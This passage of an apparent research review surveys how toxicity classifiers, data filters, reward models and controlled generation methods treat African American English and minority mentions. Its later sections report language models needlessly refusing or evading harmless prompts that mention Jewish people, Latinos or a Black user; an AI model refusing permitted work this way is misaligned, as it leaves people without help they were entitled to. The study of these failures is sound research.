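Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) reached a similar conclusion with different methods in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, then trained new versions from scratch after removing every page whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold. They also tested PPLM and an output filter that generated up to four texts and used a separate toxicity classifier to choose among them.

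For the automatic test, each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective scored them. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation:

| Method | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 44% | 87% |
| Training filter at 0.2 (85% of pages kept) | 28% | 63% |
| Training filter at 0.1 (57% kept) | 20% | 56% |
| Training filter at 0.05 (22% kept) | 17% | 41% |
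| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Strictest training filter, output filter and PPLM | 1% | 8% |

Human raters in Welbl and colleagues' study agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, and found the texts about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, saw quality drop. Welbl and colleagues used a larger model and mostly gentler methods, and did not test GeDi.

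#### When a high score stops meaning much

After strong detoxification, most of Perspective's remaining high scores were mistakes. Welbl and colleagues showed annotators texts that scored above 0.75 and found that far fewer were toxic than expected from the scores. Perspective gave 0.95 to a text about learning the double bass and 0.90 to a description of a beer.

Words for minority groups were common among the flagged outputs, those with a score above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all outputs from the original model and in 4.1% of its flagged outputs. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. The share of flagged outputs containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

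As filtering removed real insults, false alarms made up more of the texts the classifier still flagged, so these percentages do not mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts containing "gay" and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A developer who kept optimising against Perspective at this stage would increasingly be training the model to avoid the word "gay".

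#### Text about minorities and by them

The researchers next measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on human-written text. They used Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnic backgrounds, and tweets in both dialects. Filtering the training data raised the loss everywhere, but most for marginalised groups.

The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, and a gap appeared only after filtering. Text about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss of any ethnic group, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but then had the largest increase.

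Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The original model's loss was 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, or perplexities of about 250 and 120. The model had seen little AAE, which makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4. Perspective also scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets, so a filter based on these scores would probably remove AAE more often.

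The strictest filter also made the model worse at general language modeling. With it, the model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses distant context, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

#### Two dialects, two judges

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in each dialect as prompts. Perspective classified at least one of the original model's continuations as toxic for 72% of AAE prompts and 59% of WAE prompts. Filtering the training data most strictly lowered these figures to 22% and 14%, so AAE prompts still appeared to lead to more toxicity.

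Human raters saw no such difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the toxicity of the original model's continuations 0.11 on average after AAE and 0.10 after WAE, and that of the filtered model's 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 texts in each group, a small gap could have gone unnoticed, but the large gap in the automatic scores probably came from Perspective. Detoxification researchers who rely on Perspective alone can therefore misjudge both how toxic a model is and which users get the toxic text.

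### Other explanations for the dialect gap

Xu and colleagues accept that the difference between online comments and tweets probably caused part of the rise in perplexity. That difference can't easily explain why perplexity rose more for AAE than for WAE, since the two texts in each pair are both tweets with the same content. However, AAE is probably further from the training comments than WAE is. A classifier could therefore mislabel AAE because its training data had few similar examples, without having learned to associate AAE with toxicity.

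Someone would have to run the same methods with the same comments but corrected labels to separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues did not run this test, though their explanation is well supported by other research on toxicity datasets. The result for minority terms has a further weakness, because those tweets have no WAE counterparts and may differ from the other tweets in subject.

#### What perplexity can miss

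Perplexity depends on spelling as well as meaning. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that rare words and spelling variants can produce extreme differences between demographic terms. AAE tweets contain many such variants, which may account for much of the threefold gap that existed before any detoxification. Spelling doesn't explain why the gap grew with ω, because the tweets stayed the same.

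The measure can also hide bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for an output filter that accepts every draft it classes as harmless and accepts other drafts with a small probability ε. Any given text keeps at least ε times its original probability, because rescaling the accepted drafts can only raise it. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

$$\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

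With ε at one in a hundred million and a text of 100 tokens, this is 0.18, so perplexity rises by at most about 20%. The filter could still reject almost every text that mentions a woman. A small gap in perplexity is therefore weak evidence of fairness, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

The crowdworker test partly addresses the concern about perplexity because people judged actual continuations. But it used only 50 openings per dialect, and its judges were the same kind of people whose unfamiliarity with AAE causes annotation bias. Judges who found AAE less fluent would tend to rate plain GPT-2 lower when it continued in AAE, which would make detoxification look less harmful than it was.

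#### Perspective's part in the test

Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which tweets counted as non-toxic. If it wrongly flagged harmless AAE tweets, the test left out the tweets that a biased classifier would suppress most, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Perspective's errors could also have widened the measured gap, depending on how the researchers treated pairs in which it flagged only one version.

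#### Small models

The bias enters through the labels and the classifier, and a larger base model does not correct either. A model larger than those in the two studies may still handle AAE better without guidance, and guidance could then draw on that greater ability.

### Newer filters and reward models

Recent studies have mostly examined the components that carry the bias, without repeating the GPT-2 experiment on newer models. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) still cites Xu and colleagues for the claim that detoxification works worse on AAE.

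Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models, the successors of attribute classifiers, on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. The models picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average when a program had translated the requests and answers into AAE. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also gave higher scores to the WAE versions than to the translated ones.

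The translations may partly explain this result, since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of one of the two translation tools at only about 3 out of 5. On real tweets and speech, including the pairs that Xu and colleagues used, six reward models scored the WAE versions higher, nine scored the AAE originals higher and two showed no significant difference. This test gave the reward models a text without any request, which is not how developers use them, but it still suggests that not all reward models favor WAE.

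Filters for training data show a more consistent pattern, but the evidence has a flaw. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automated filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than WAE. But they identified the AAE pages with a program developed on tweets. AAE speakers checked a sample of pages from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of those the program had given a probability above 0.8 of being AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a good filter should remove.

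In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested how four filters and three guardrails treat mentions of minorities. Guardrails are models that check prompts or outputs for unsafe content. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard classed 38.1% of those about transgender people as unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those about cisgender people, and 30.1% of those about women, compared with 19.4% of those about men. The other two guardrails showed the same pattern, although one list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often.

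Two linguistics students read 500 of the study's sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates the usual rate of false alarms. An earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), likewise found that filters reduce harmful content but leave vulnerable groups less represented in the training data.

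### Correcting the classifier

If the bias comes from the classifier, the obvious remedy is to fix the classifier before using it to guide a model. To reduce sampling bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the words most over-represented in toxic comments. This reduced the variation in false alarms between identity terms by 29%, whereas adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. Overall, the classifier still separated toxic from harmless comments almost as well as before.

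#### Replacing one word at a time

Causal ATE (average treatment effect) needs no new data. In *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023) judge a word by how much the toxicity changes when another word replaces it. In the sentence "Muslims are idiots", replacing "Muslims" with "neighbours" still leaves an insult, so "Muslims" contributed little to the toxicity. Replacing "idiots" with "friendly" removes the insult.

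For a word $w$, the method takes every sentence $s$ that contains it, replaces the word with likely alternatives to get new sentences $s'$, and averages the change in the classifier's score $f$:

$$\mathrm{ATE}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{s\ni w}\left[f(s)-\mathbb{E}_{w'}f(s')\right]$$

In the simplest version, a new sentence then gets the highest ATE among its words as its toxicity score.

Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that a spurious word can score at most 0.25. Their proof uses a simple classifier that rates each word by the share $p$ of its sentences that are toxic, and rates a sentence by its worst word. It makes two assumptions: the replacement is less toxic than the rest of the sentence, and every toxic sentence with the spurious word also contains a worse word. In toxic sentences, the worse word sets the score, so replacing the spurious one changes nothing. In harmless sentences, which make up a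 share of $1-p$, the replacement lowers the score by at most $p$. The average is therefore at most

$$p(1-p)\le 0.25$$

For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, with $p$ at about 0.58, the limit would be 0.24.

These are the scores for two words before and after the correction, on one of the two datasets in the study:

| Classifier | "Gay" | "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.470 → 0.167 | 0.300 → 0.108 |
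| Support vector machine | 0.371 → 0.154 | 0.282 → 0.052 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.653 → 0.204 | 0.335 → 0.071 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.657 → 0.107 | 0.510 → 0.047 |
| Neural network, one layer | 1.000 → 0.197 | 0.000 → 0.059 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.993 → 0.165 | 0.000 → 0.097 |

All the corrected scores are below 0.25, but some of the neural networks' scores rose from zero. Madhavan and Wadhawan suspect that the networks overfitted the other dataset, where most of the networks' scores were also close to zero. The tables cover only words for social groups, so they don't show whether real insults keep a high score. A method that gave every word a score of zero would look even better in these tables. The study also doesn't use the classifier scores to guide a language model.

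The second assumption limits what the method can fix, because it fits sampling bias, where "gay" appears next to an actual insult, but not annotation bias. If annotators label "I saw his ass yesterday" as toxic, replacing "ass" lowers the score, since the sentence has no worse word, and the method would then confirm the annotators' mistake.

In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) use prompts to refine a language model's toxicity judgements without retraining it. They report that differences between groups on benchmark datasets shrank while toxicity predictions remained stable.

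A correction that is good enough for moderation may still be too weak for guided decoding. Suppose it raises the score of the harmless AAE word from the earlier example to 0.90, while the WAE word stays at 0.95. Guidance then lowers the relative odds of the AAE word by only about 5% at ω = 1, but by about 80% at ω = 30.

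## Whether prompts and conditional models inherit the same bias

Xu and colleagues wrote that prompts and conditional language models "will likely exhibit the same type of biases" as the four detoxification methods they tested. They reasoned that these methods differ widely yet all showed the problem, which points to the labelled data as the cause rather than any one method. They tested neither prompts nor CTRL, a conditional language model, so the claim is a prediction for both families.

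A controlled model can treat groups unequally for three reasons. It can inherit a bias from the labels or sorted texts used to teach it the attribute, which is the case the prediction covers. It can keep a bias from the base model. The wording of a request can also add a bias that would not otherwise have appeared. These causes need different remedies. For example, better toxicity labels would not help a model pretrained on very little AAE.

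### When the context outweighs the code

In a conditional language model, the surrounding text can weaken the code's influence on the output. If articles on technical subjects usually have long headlines, the model learns to infer headline length from the article as well as from the code. This causes problems only when the two conflict, as when someone asks for a short headline on a technical article.

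Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, measured this at Microsoft with BART, a small model that turns one text into another. They trained it on three tasks, each with a control code in front of the input:

- For news headlines, the code was "short" or "long", with the limit at 55 characters.
- For meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews of a scientific paper, the code gave the type of the next sentence, such as "strength" or "weakness".
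- For search advertisements, the code gave the selling point, such as price or location.

The context predicted the attribute. A classifier given only the news article predicted the length of its headline correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always predicting "long".

The researchers then generated text with every code for every input. Some codes matched the text that a person had originally written for that input, and others conflicted with it. The table shows how often the output had the requested attribute, first for ordinary training and then after two corrections. (The first two headline figures come from a different test set than the other three.)

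| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code matches the original text | 89.6% | 90% | 76% |
| Code conflicts with the original text | 64.1% | 75% | 65% |
| All codes, ordinary training | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| All codes, after resampling | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| All codes, after FAST | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

For one meta-review where the reviews were favourable, the model generated praise when given the code "weakness". Some conflicting requests are unreasonable, since there is not always something to say about the authors' rebuttal in a meta-review. But almost any article can have a short headline, and headlines showed the largest drop.

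#### Two ways to break the link

The first correction, resampling, gives each training example $i$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{p(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $p(a_i\mid x_i)$ is the estimated probability of its attribute given its context. Suppose that 80 of 100 technical articles have long headlines. Each of these gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the 20 with short headlines gets a weight of 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, so the subject no longer predicts the length.

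Resampling nearly removed the link from the training data, but it improved the models only slightly. It repeats the rare examples many times, and the output also became less similar to human-written text. When Chai and colleagues drew a smaller headline sample without repeats, control improved by 2.3 percentage points without this loss of similarity.

The second correction, FAST, creates the missing examples:

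1. It trains an ordinary model with control codes.
2. The model writes a new text for each input with every code that the original text did not have.
3. A classifier discards the new texts that lack the requested attribute.
4. A new model trains on the original and the remaining new texts.

The classifier discarded 25% to 40% of the new texts. Without this step, accuracy was 7 to 12 points lower, because many of the texts contradicted their codes.

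The improvement is real but probably smaller than the table indicates. For meta-reviews and advertisements, the classifier that filtered the new texts also scored the results. When trained judges sorted the advertisements instead, the share with the requested selling point rose from 52.1% to 58.4%, about half the gain measured with the classifier. Even after FAST, more than one headline in six had the wrong length.

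### When the code brings something else with it

Headline length is harmless, but the same kind of correlation can link an attribute to a social stereotype. Hu and Li (2022) tested this in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* by choosing training texts with strong correlations. In the customer reviews, where the control code was sentiment, 90% of those about restaurants were positive and 90% of those about other businesses were negative. In the short biographies, where the control code was gender, 95% of the women had occupations from a group that included nurse, dietitian and paralegal, and 95% of the men had ones from a group that included rapper, DJ and surgeon.

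The subject of a review is a *confounder* here, meaning a third factor linked to both the attribute and the text. If $z$ stands for the confounder, an ordinary conditional model learns

$$p(x\mid a)=\sum_z p(x\mid a,z)\,p(z\mid a)$$

The last factor carries the bias. If restaurants and other businesses each get half the reviews, 90% of the positive reviews are about restaurants, so a request for a positive review will usually produce one about a restaurant. Hu and Li want the distribution that would result if someone set the attribute without regard to the subject:

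$$p(x\mid do(a))=\sum_z p(x\mid a,z)\,p(z)$$

With this formula, only half of the positive reviews would be about restaurants.

This is difficult because $z$ is mostly unknown. The researchers gave the model the subject of fewer than 2% of the reviews, and it had to infer the rest as a hidden vector. During training, the model also rewrites each text with the opposite attribute. One part of the loss rewards rewrites that a classifier labels with the new attribute, and another requires the hidden vector to stay the same, so that a negative restaurant review becomes a positive restaurant review.

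In the table, "bias" is how often the subject or occupation matched the correlation in the training data. A score of 50 means no correlation.

| Model | Reviews: control | Reviews: bias | Biographies: control | Biographies: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 79.1 | 78.7 | 95.5 | 84.7 |
| Same, with the confounder as a second code | 80.3 | 78.9 | 93.3 | 72.3 |
| GeDi | 80.9 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 75.2 |
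| Causal model without the hidden-vector requirement | 91.1 | 89.2 | 97.3 | 70.1 |
| Full causal model | 96.3 | 59.8 | 99.2 | 62.4 |

The ordinary models copied almost all of the bias. The classifiers that measured it were right about 85% of the time for reviews and 90% for biographies. If their errors were spread evenly, a model that reproduced the correlations exactly would score about 78 on reviews and 86 on biographies, close to the observed 78.7 and 84.7.

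In the fourth row, the attribute classifier was trained on the same skewed reviews, so rewarding the model for satisfying it improved control but raised the bias from 78.7 to 89.2. The full method removed most of the bias. Human raters, who judged 100 sentences from each model, put its bias at 56% for reviews and 60% for biographies. For biographies, perplexity nearly doubled, from 17 to 32.

Hu and Li deliberately built these correlations into the data, so their results show how a conditional model behaves when trained on a skewed corpus, not how skewed ordinary corpora are. The labels were largely correct, so the bias came from sampling rather than from annotators misreading a dialect.

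Experiments have shown that conditional language models inherit correlations from their training texts, which partly confirms the prediction. There is only indirect evidence that they also inherit annotators' errors about AAE. This claim applies more to codes that mark text as "good" or "bad", which would pass on a toxicity classifier's mistakes, than to CTRL's source codes, which involve no judgement of what is toxic.

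### What a soft prompt would learn from biased labels

Training a soft prompt makes a chosen set of texts more probable, so the effect of biased labels depends on which texts end up in that set. Suppose that 1,000 harmless comments include 100 in AAE. Annotators wrongly label 40 of the AAE comments and 45 of the others as toxic. They also correctly label 100 real insults, 10 of them in AAE. (All these numbers are invented.)

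The non-toxic set now contains 915 comments, of which 60, or 6.6%, are in AAE. A plain soft prompt trained on this set would learn a rate of AAE about a third lower than the true rate for non-toxic text. It is not trained on the toxic set, so the errors have no further effect on it.

A contrastive prefix also learns from the difference between the sets. Of the 185 comments in the toxic set, 50 (27%) are in AAE, about four times the share in the non-toxic set, so the prefix would learn to treat AAE as a sign of toxicity. The contrast that helps these prefixes avoid insults would also make them more prone to this error. DisCup's prompt would inherit its classifier's bias directly.

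A soft prompt can absorb accidental features of its training texts, as Zhang and Song's count of film words shows. It may have too few trained parameters to store much about a dialect, but it may need little storage to make the frozen model avoid a dialect that the model already recognises.

Chai and colleagues suggest that resampling could work well for prefix-tuning, because a method that trains few parameters is less likely to memorise repeated examples. Resampling would address correlations between context and attribute, but it would not correct wrong labels.

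The argument that soft prompts inherit bias is indirect, because it is based on the training objective and on similar effects with topics, not on measurements of how these prompts treat AAE.

### Written prompts and the missing labels

The prompt "write a respectful reply" can produce biased output even though the user supplies no labelled texts. The model learned what counts as respectful from its pretraining text, demonstrations and preference data, and any of these can be biased, as can any examples in the prompt.

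#### What the base model already has

AAE is rare in pretraining text, and several automated filters may make it rarer. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) measured the consequences in recent models, using reasoning problems written in both AAE and WAE. All nine base models, which came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had not been trained to follow instructions, were worse at predicting the AAE versions. The average gap corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

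The models trained to follow instructions also solved fewer of the AAE problems. Rewriting a problem in AAE lowered the accuracy of the nine smaller models by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.2 points for random typing errors or translation into another language. The gap also appeared in larger models and in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each comparison used about 300 problems, so a small gap in any one model could be chance, but a consistent gap across model families is less likely to be.

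The tokenizer was one possible cause of the accuracy gap between dialects, because it splits unfamiliar spellings into more pieces. Yang fed the text to the models one character at a time, so that both dialects were split in the same way. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so it probably comes from what the models learned. Yang trained no models, however, and so cannot say at which stage of training the gap arose.

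Older models also misread AAE. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, by Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), AAE speakers rewrote 346 texts in WAE, and models translated such texts in both directions. The speakers who judged the results found that the models' WAE versions often lost the original's meaning or tone. A fine-tuned model left "he faded" unchanged instead of saying that the man was high. ChatGPT turned a line about being wild since childhood into one about "my time in juvenile detention". Meaning was also lost in texts without offensive words, so such words were not the main cause.

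These results show that language models have a dialect bias even when no one asks for an attribute, and that a written prompt doesn't remove it. They don't show that asking for harmless text makes the bias worse, as guidance did in GPT-2. Testing that would require comparing the same instructed model with and without the request, on openings in both dialects.

#### What preference data could add

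Preference training relies on labels too, and a reward model's errors can spread to the language model trained on its scores.

Mire and colleagues, who found that 17 reward models were less accurate on AAE, also give examples of the errors. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was written in WAE, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number. After a program translated the exchange into AAE, the model scored the answer with the number higher. Another reward model scored a supportive answer above a refusal when a user asked in WAE where to have a sick dog put down, but scored the refusal higher when the exchange was in AAE.

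All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to WAE answers than to AAE answers when the request was in AAE. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn not to reply in the user's dialect. Some users may prefer this, since in another study AAE speakers considered a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. But the reward models apply the preference regardless of what each user wants.

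Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. The test changed only the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, so a model that scored content alone would give both versions equal scores. Eight of the ten gave unequal scores, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models favoured WAE for problems about algorithms and AAE for logic and planning. The direction also varied within one family, where a reward model based on plain Llama favoured WAE and one based on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE.

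Reward models' scores therefore depend on dialect in ways unrelated to the quality of an answer, though the effect is not simply a penalty on AAE. Biased preferences could plausibly lead to biased text, but the evidence is indirect because both studies tested finished reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

### When a harmless request names a group

Xu and colleagues also predicted that controlled models would avoid mentioning minorities. The clearest form of avoidance in an instructed model is a refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights on harmless and harmful prompts, with two language models judging the answers.

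In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The slightly older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. These refusals seem to have depended more on the mention of a group than on what the user said about it.

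Safety does not require these refusals. Across the 21 models, the rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers. On another dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the harmful ones.

Sampling bias produces a similar pattern in a toxicity classifier. If most requests that mention Jewish people in the safety-training data are hateful, a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a warning sign. Al Hasan and Biswas did not examine that data, but they found that refusal rates were similar across versions and sizes of the same model family. They take this as a sign that safety training matters more than a model's size or design. With only a few versions per family, the difference between the Llama and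 Qwen families was not statistically significant.

Models also refuse harmful requests unevenly, which is a different problem. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to write insults and stereotypes about 41 groups. The models refused most often when the target was Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or, in most cases, transgender, and less often when it was American, French or Taoist. Refusals protect the groups here, so the lower rates mean less protection. Still, Jewish people appear near the top of both lists, which would fit a model that has learned to link certain group names with refusing, whatever the request.

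Needless refusals thus indirectly support the prediction for written prompts. They show an instructed model avoiding harmless text about minorities, but researchers have not traced this avoidance to biased labels.

### When the request says who is asking

A request can also change a model's behaviour by describing the user or giving the model an identity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Before each one, the user gave a gender, an occupation and an identity. Changing "White" to "Black" raised Gemma's rate of unhelpful answers by 7.5 percentage points, and changing it to "Singaporean" lowered the rate by 1.8 points. Qwen completed every sentence, whatever the identity.

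Nearly all of Gemma's 1,743 failures were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit refusals. The tone could also change. After a question about anarchism in Algeria, the model wished the Black user luck with "your sales work".

Haq and Saldías also tried requests with no stated identity, with the instruction written in AAE or Singaporean English, and conclude that dialect makes models less cautious. Their counts for AAE don't support this. Gemma gave 630 evasive answers when the user claimed to be Black, compared with 116 to the AAE instruction and 95 to a plain instruction in standard English. Evasive answers fell because the self-description was left out, and the AAE wording didn't reduce them further. The study also used only one invented sentence for each dialect, so it provides little evidence of how the models treat real speakers.

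Majority identities can also have an effect. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), describing the speaker as straight made Claude 20 points more likely to refuse when the target was bisexual. Describing the speaker as blind made refusals about 16 points less likely across the tested pairs. Refusals seem to depend partly on who tells the joke, as people's reactions often do, but the models infer the teller's intent from a single word.

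In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues prompted 16 models to take on one of 15 identities and then label texts, for example by rating how offensive they were. The models refused to label texts most often as a Black person (14.7% on average), but nearly as often as a white person (12.3%), compared with 4.2% as an able-bodied person. Any mention of race seems to have made some models refuse more often, which differs from a bias against one group.

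The wording of a request can therefore add bias, but the effect varies greatly between models. When rating offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B never refused. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of assigned identities, because the choice of model and task matters more. A newer model can also refuse more often than the one it replaces. Google's Gemma 7B refused 0.2% of these requests, while its successor, Gemma 2 9B, refused 13.2%. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused when the prompt left out the identity.

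## Failures on unfamiliar text and under strong guidance

A classifier can steer a language model badly even if every label in its training data is right. One cause is *distribution shift*, when the classifier scores text unlike its training data. Another is *over-optimisation*, when a program optimises so strongly for a high score that it produces text the classifier scores incorrectly.

### One meaning, many kinds of text

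Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, separate what an attribute means from the text it applies to. The meaning is $p^*(y\mid x)$, the true probability that text $x$ has the label $y$, with $y=1$ for toxic and $y=0$ for harmless. They assume that this probability stays fixed while the distribution of the model's text, $p_h(x)$, changes with the prompt $h$. By Bayes' rule, to avoid ever being toxic, a chatbot should weight the probability $p_h(x)$ of each possible reply by $p^*(y=0\mid x)$.

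Nobody knows $p^*$, so developers replace it with a classifier $p_\theta$, which they train to minimise

$$R_D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_D(x)\,p^*(y\mid x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $p_D$ is the distribution of the training text, such as comments from a forum. Users, however, depend on the same loss with $p_h$ in place of $p_D$, and each prompt has its own $p_h$.

Suppose toxic posts on a forum are full of grammatical mistakes and civil posts are not. A classifier trained on these posts could tell them apart by detecting the mistakes. Language models write grammatically, so this classifier would let their insults through. It could also reject a harmless reply written in a hurried style.

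Assuming that a text has a fixed meaning is a simplification, because its toxicity can depend on more than the words. In a study by Sap and colleagues, annotators rated the same tweets differently when they knew the writer's dialect or likely race.

### Training a classifier to ignore accidental clues

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is invariant learning. It divides the training data into groups, called environments, in which the accidental clues differ in strength. Bad grammar might signal toxicity on Reddit but not under newspaper articles, for example. The aim is a single classifier that is the best possible one in every environment $e$ at once:

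$$\min_\theta\sum_e R_e(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}R_e(\theta')\ \text{for every } e$$

A classifier that relied on grammar would fail this condition in the newspaper comments. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so practical versions add a penalty, weighted by β, to the ordinary loss.

Developers rarely know which clues are accidental, so Zheng and colleagues try to remove the genuine ones. They scramble the words of each comment, or keep only its metadata, and train a second classifier on what remains. They then group comments with similar predictions into the same environment. Scrambling is a crude way to remove genuine clues, since a word like "idiot" is just as insulting in any position, and it didn't help in their tests on real text.

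#### Planted clues

In one synthetic test, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data, but to the harmless comments in the test data, so a classifier that learned to rely on grammar would mislabel the test comments. A classifier with ordinary training got only 6% of them right. Invariant learning with the strongest penalty raised this to 16%, still far below the 50% expected from random guessing on balanced classes. Another test put an artificial token before each comment that usually matched the comment's label. Invariant classifiers did better than ordinary ones when that link weakened or reversed.

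#### Text written by GPT-3

To study a natural shift, the researchers trained classifiers on Civil Comments and tested them on text that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. Some of the text continued sentences from web pages, and the rest answered a template that asked for a "creative, but controversial" or a hateful statement by someone in one of 25 professions. The table compares ordinary training with the most successful invariant method.

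| Training | Web sentences: loss | Web sentences: F1 | Template: loss | Template: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| Invariant, tuned on GPT-3 text | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

A classifier that always predicted a 50% chance of toxicity would have a loss of 0.69. The ordinary classifier did worse than this on the template text because it often assigned high probability to the wrong label. Invariant learning made it much less overconfident but hardly any better at telling toxic text from harmless text.

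Even this improvement depended on using labelled GPT-3 text from the same prompts to choose β. When the researchers chose β with the training comments alone, no invariant method was significantly better than ordinary training. On the web sentences, none was significantly better whichever way they chose β.

Perspective also did worse on the template text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the human labels was 0.36 for the web sentences and 0.15 for the template text. It was designed for online comments, which are probably more like the web sentences than the template text.

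### Unfamiliar combinations of attributes

Conditional and prompted models don't need a separate classifier, but they can also fail on requests unlike their training examples. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* by withholding combinations of attributes from training. A model might learn from positive reviews by men and negative reviews by women, and then have to write a negative review in the style of a man.

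The tests used four collections of reviews, each with between 8 and 40 combinations of attributes. In one test, half of the combinations were missing from the training data. In a harder one, the training data had only as many combinations as needed to include every attribute. Each cell gives the average accuracy on familiar combinations, then on new ones. "Control codes" means a GPT-2 model trained like CTRL.

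| Method | Half of the combinations missing | As few combinations as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Control codes | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |
| Llama 2, five examples | 63.0% → 42.1% | 62.8% → 43.0% |
| FUDGE | 57.2% → 41.5% | 58.0% → 40.9% |
| PPLM | 42.3% → 39.6% | 43.1% → 40.2% |

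Every method did worse on new combinations. PPLM's control declined the least, but it was weak to begin with. On one of the four collections, PPLM scored 42.5% and 40.6% on new combinations, while random guessing would score about 42.5%. Control codes handled new combinations best, though they also did worse when the training data had few combinations.

Zhong and colleagues think that the models treat a new combination of attributes as if it were a similar, familiar one. A model that has seen "positive, sport, past tense" may still write "The book sparked my love for sports" when asked for the present tense. To try to correct this, they made a trial update on one batch of texts, measured the loss on another batch that recombined the same attributes, and used both losses for the real update. This helped in most cases, but by no more than 3.64 percentage points.

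The low scores of the prompted models are harder to interpret. They came from classifiers trained on the same review collections, whose labels include the writer's gender, and a model can't learn much about how those labels work from five examples.

A new subject can be as unfamiliar to a model as a new combination. Lester and colleagues' soft prompts worked fairly well on new subjects, but Zhang and Song's soft prompts and CTRL's codes both introduced the subject of their training texts into text about other things.

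### Why the highest scores attract errors

Suppose a classifier ranks 95% of a model's drafts correctly and is wrong only about the 5% it scores highest. A random draft has a 5% chance of being one it misjudges. If a program writes ten drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the kept draft is misjudged rises to 40%, and with fifty drafts it rises to 92%. Selecting from more drafts makes the classifier's errors more likely to affect the output, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

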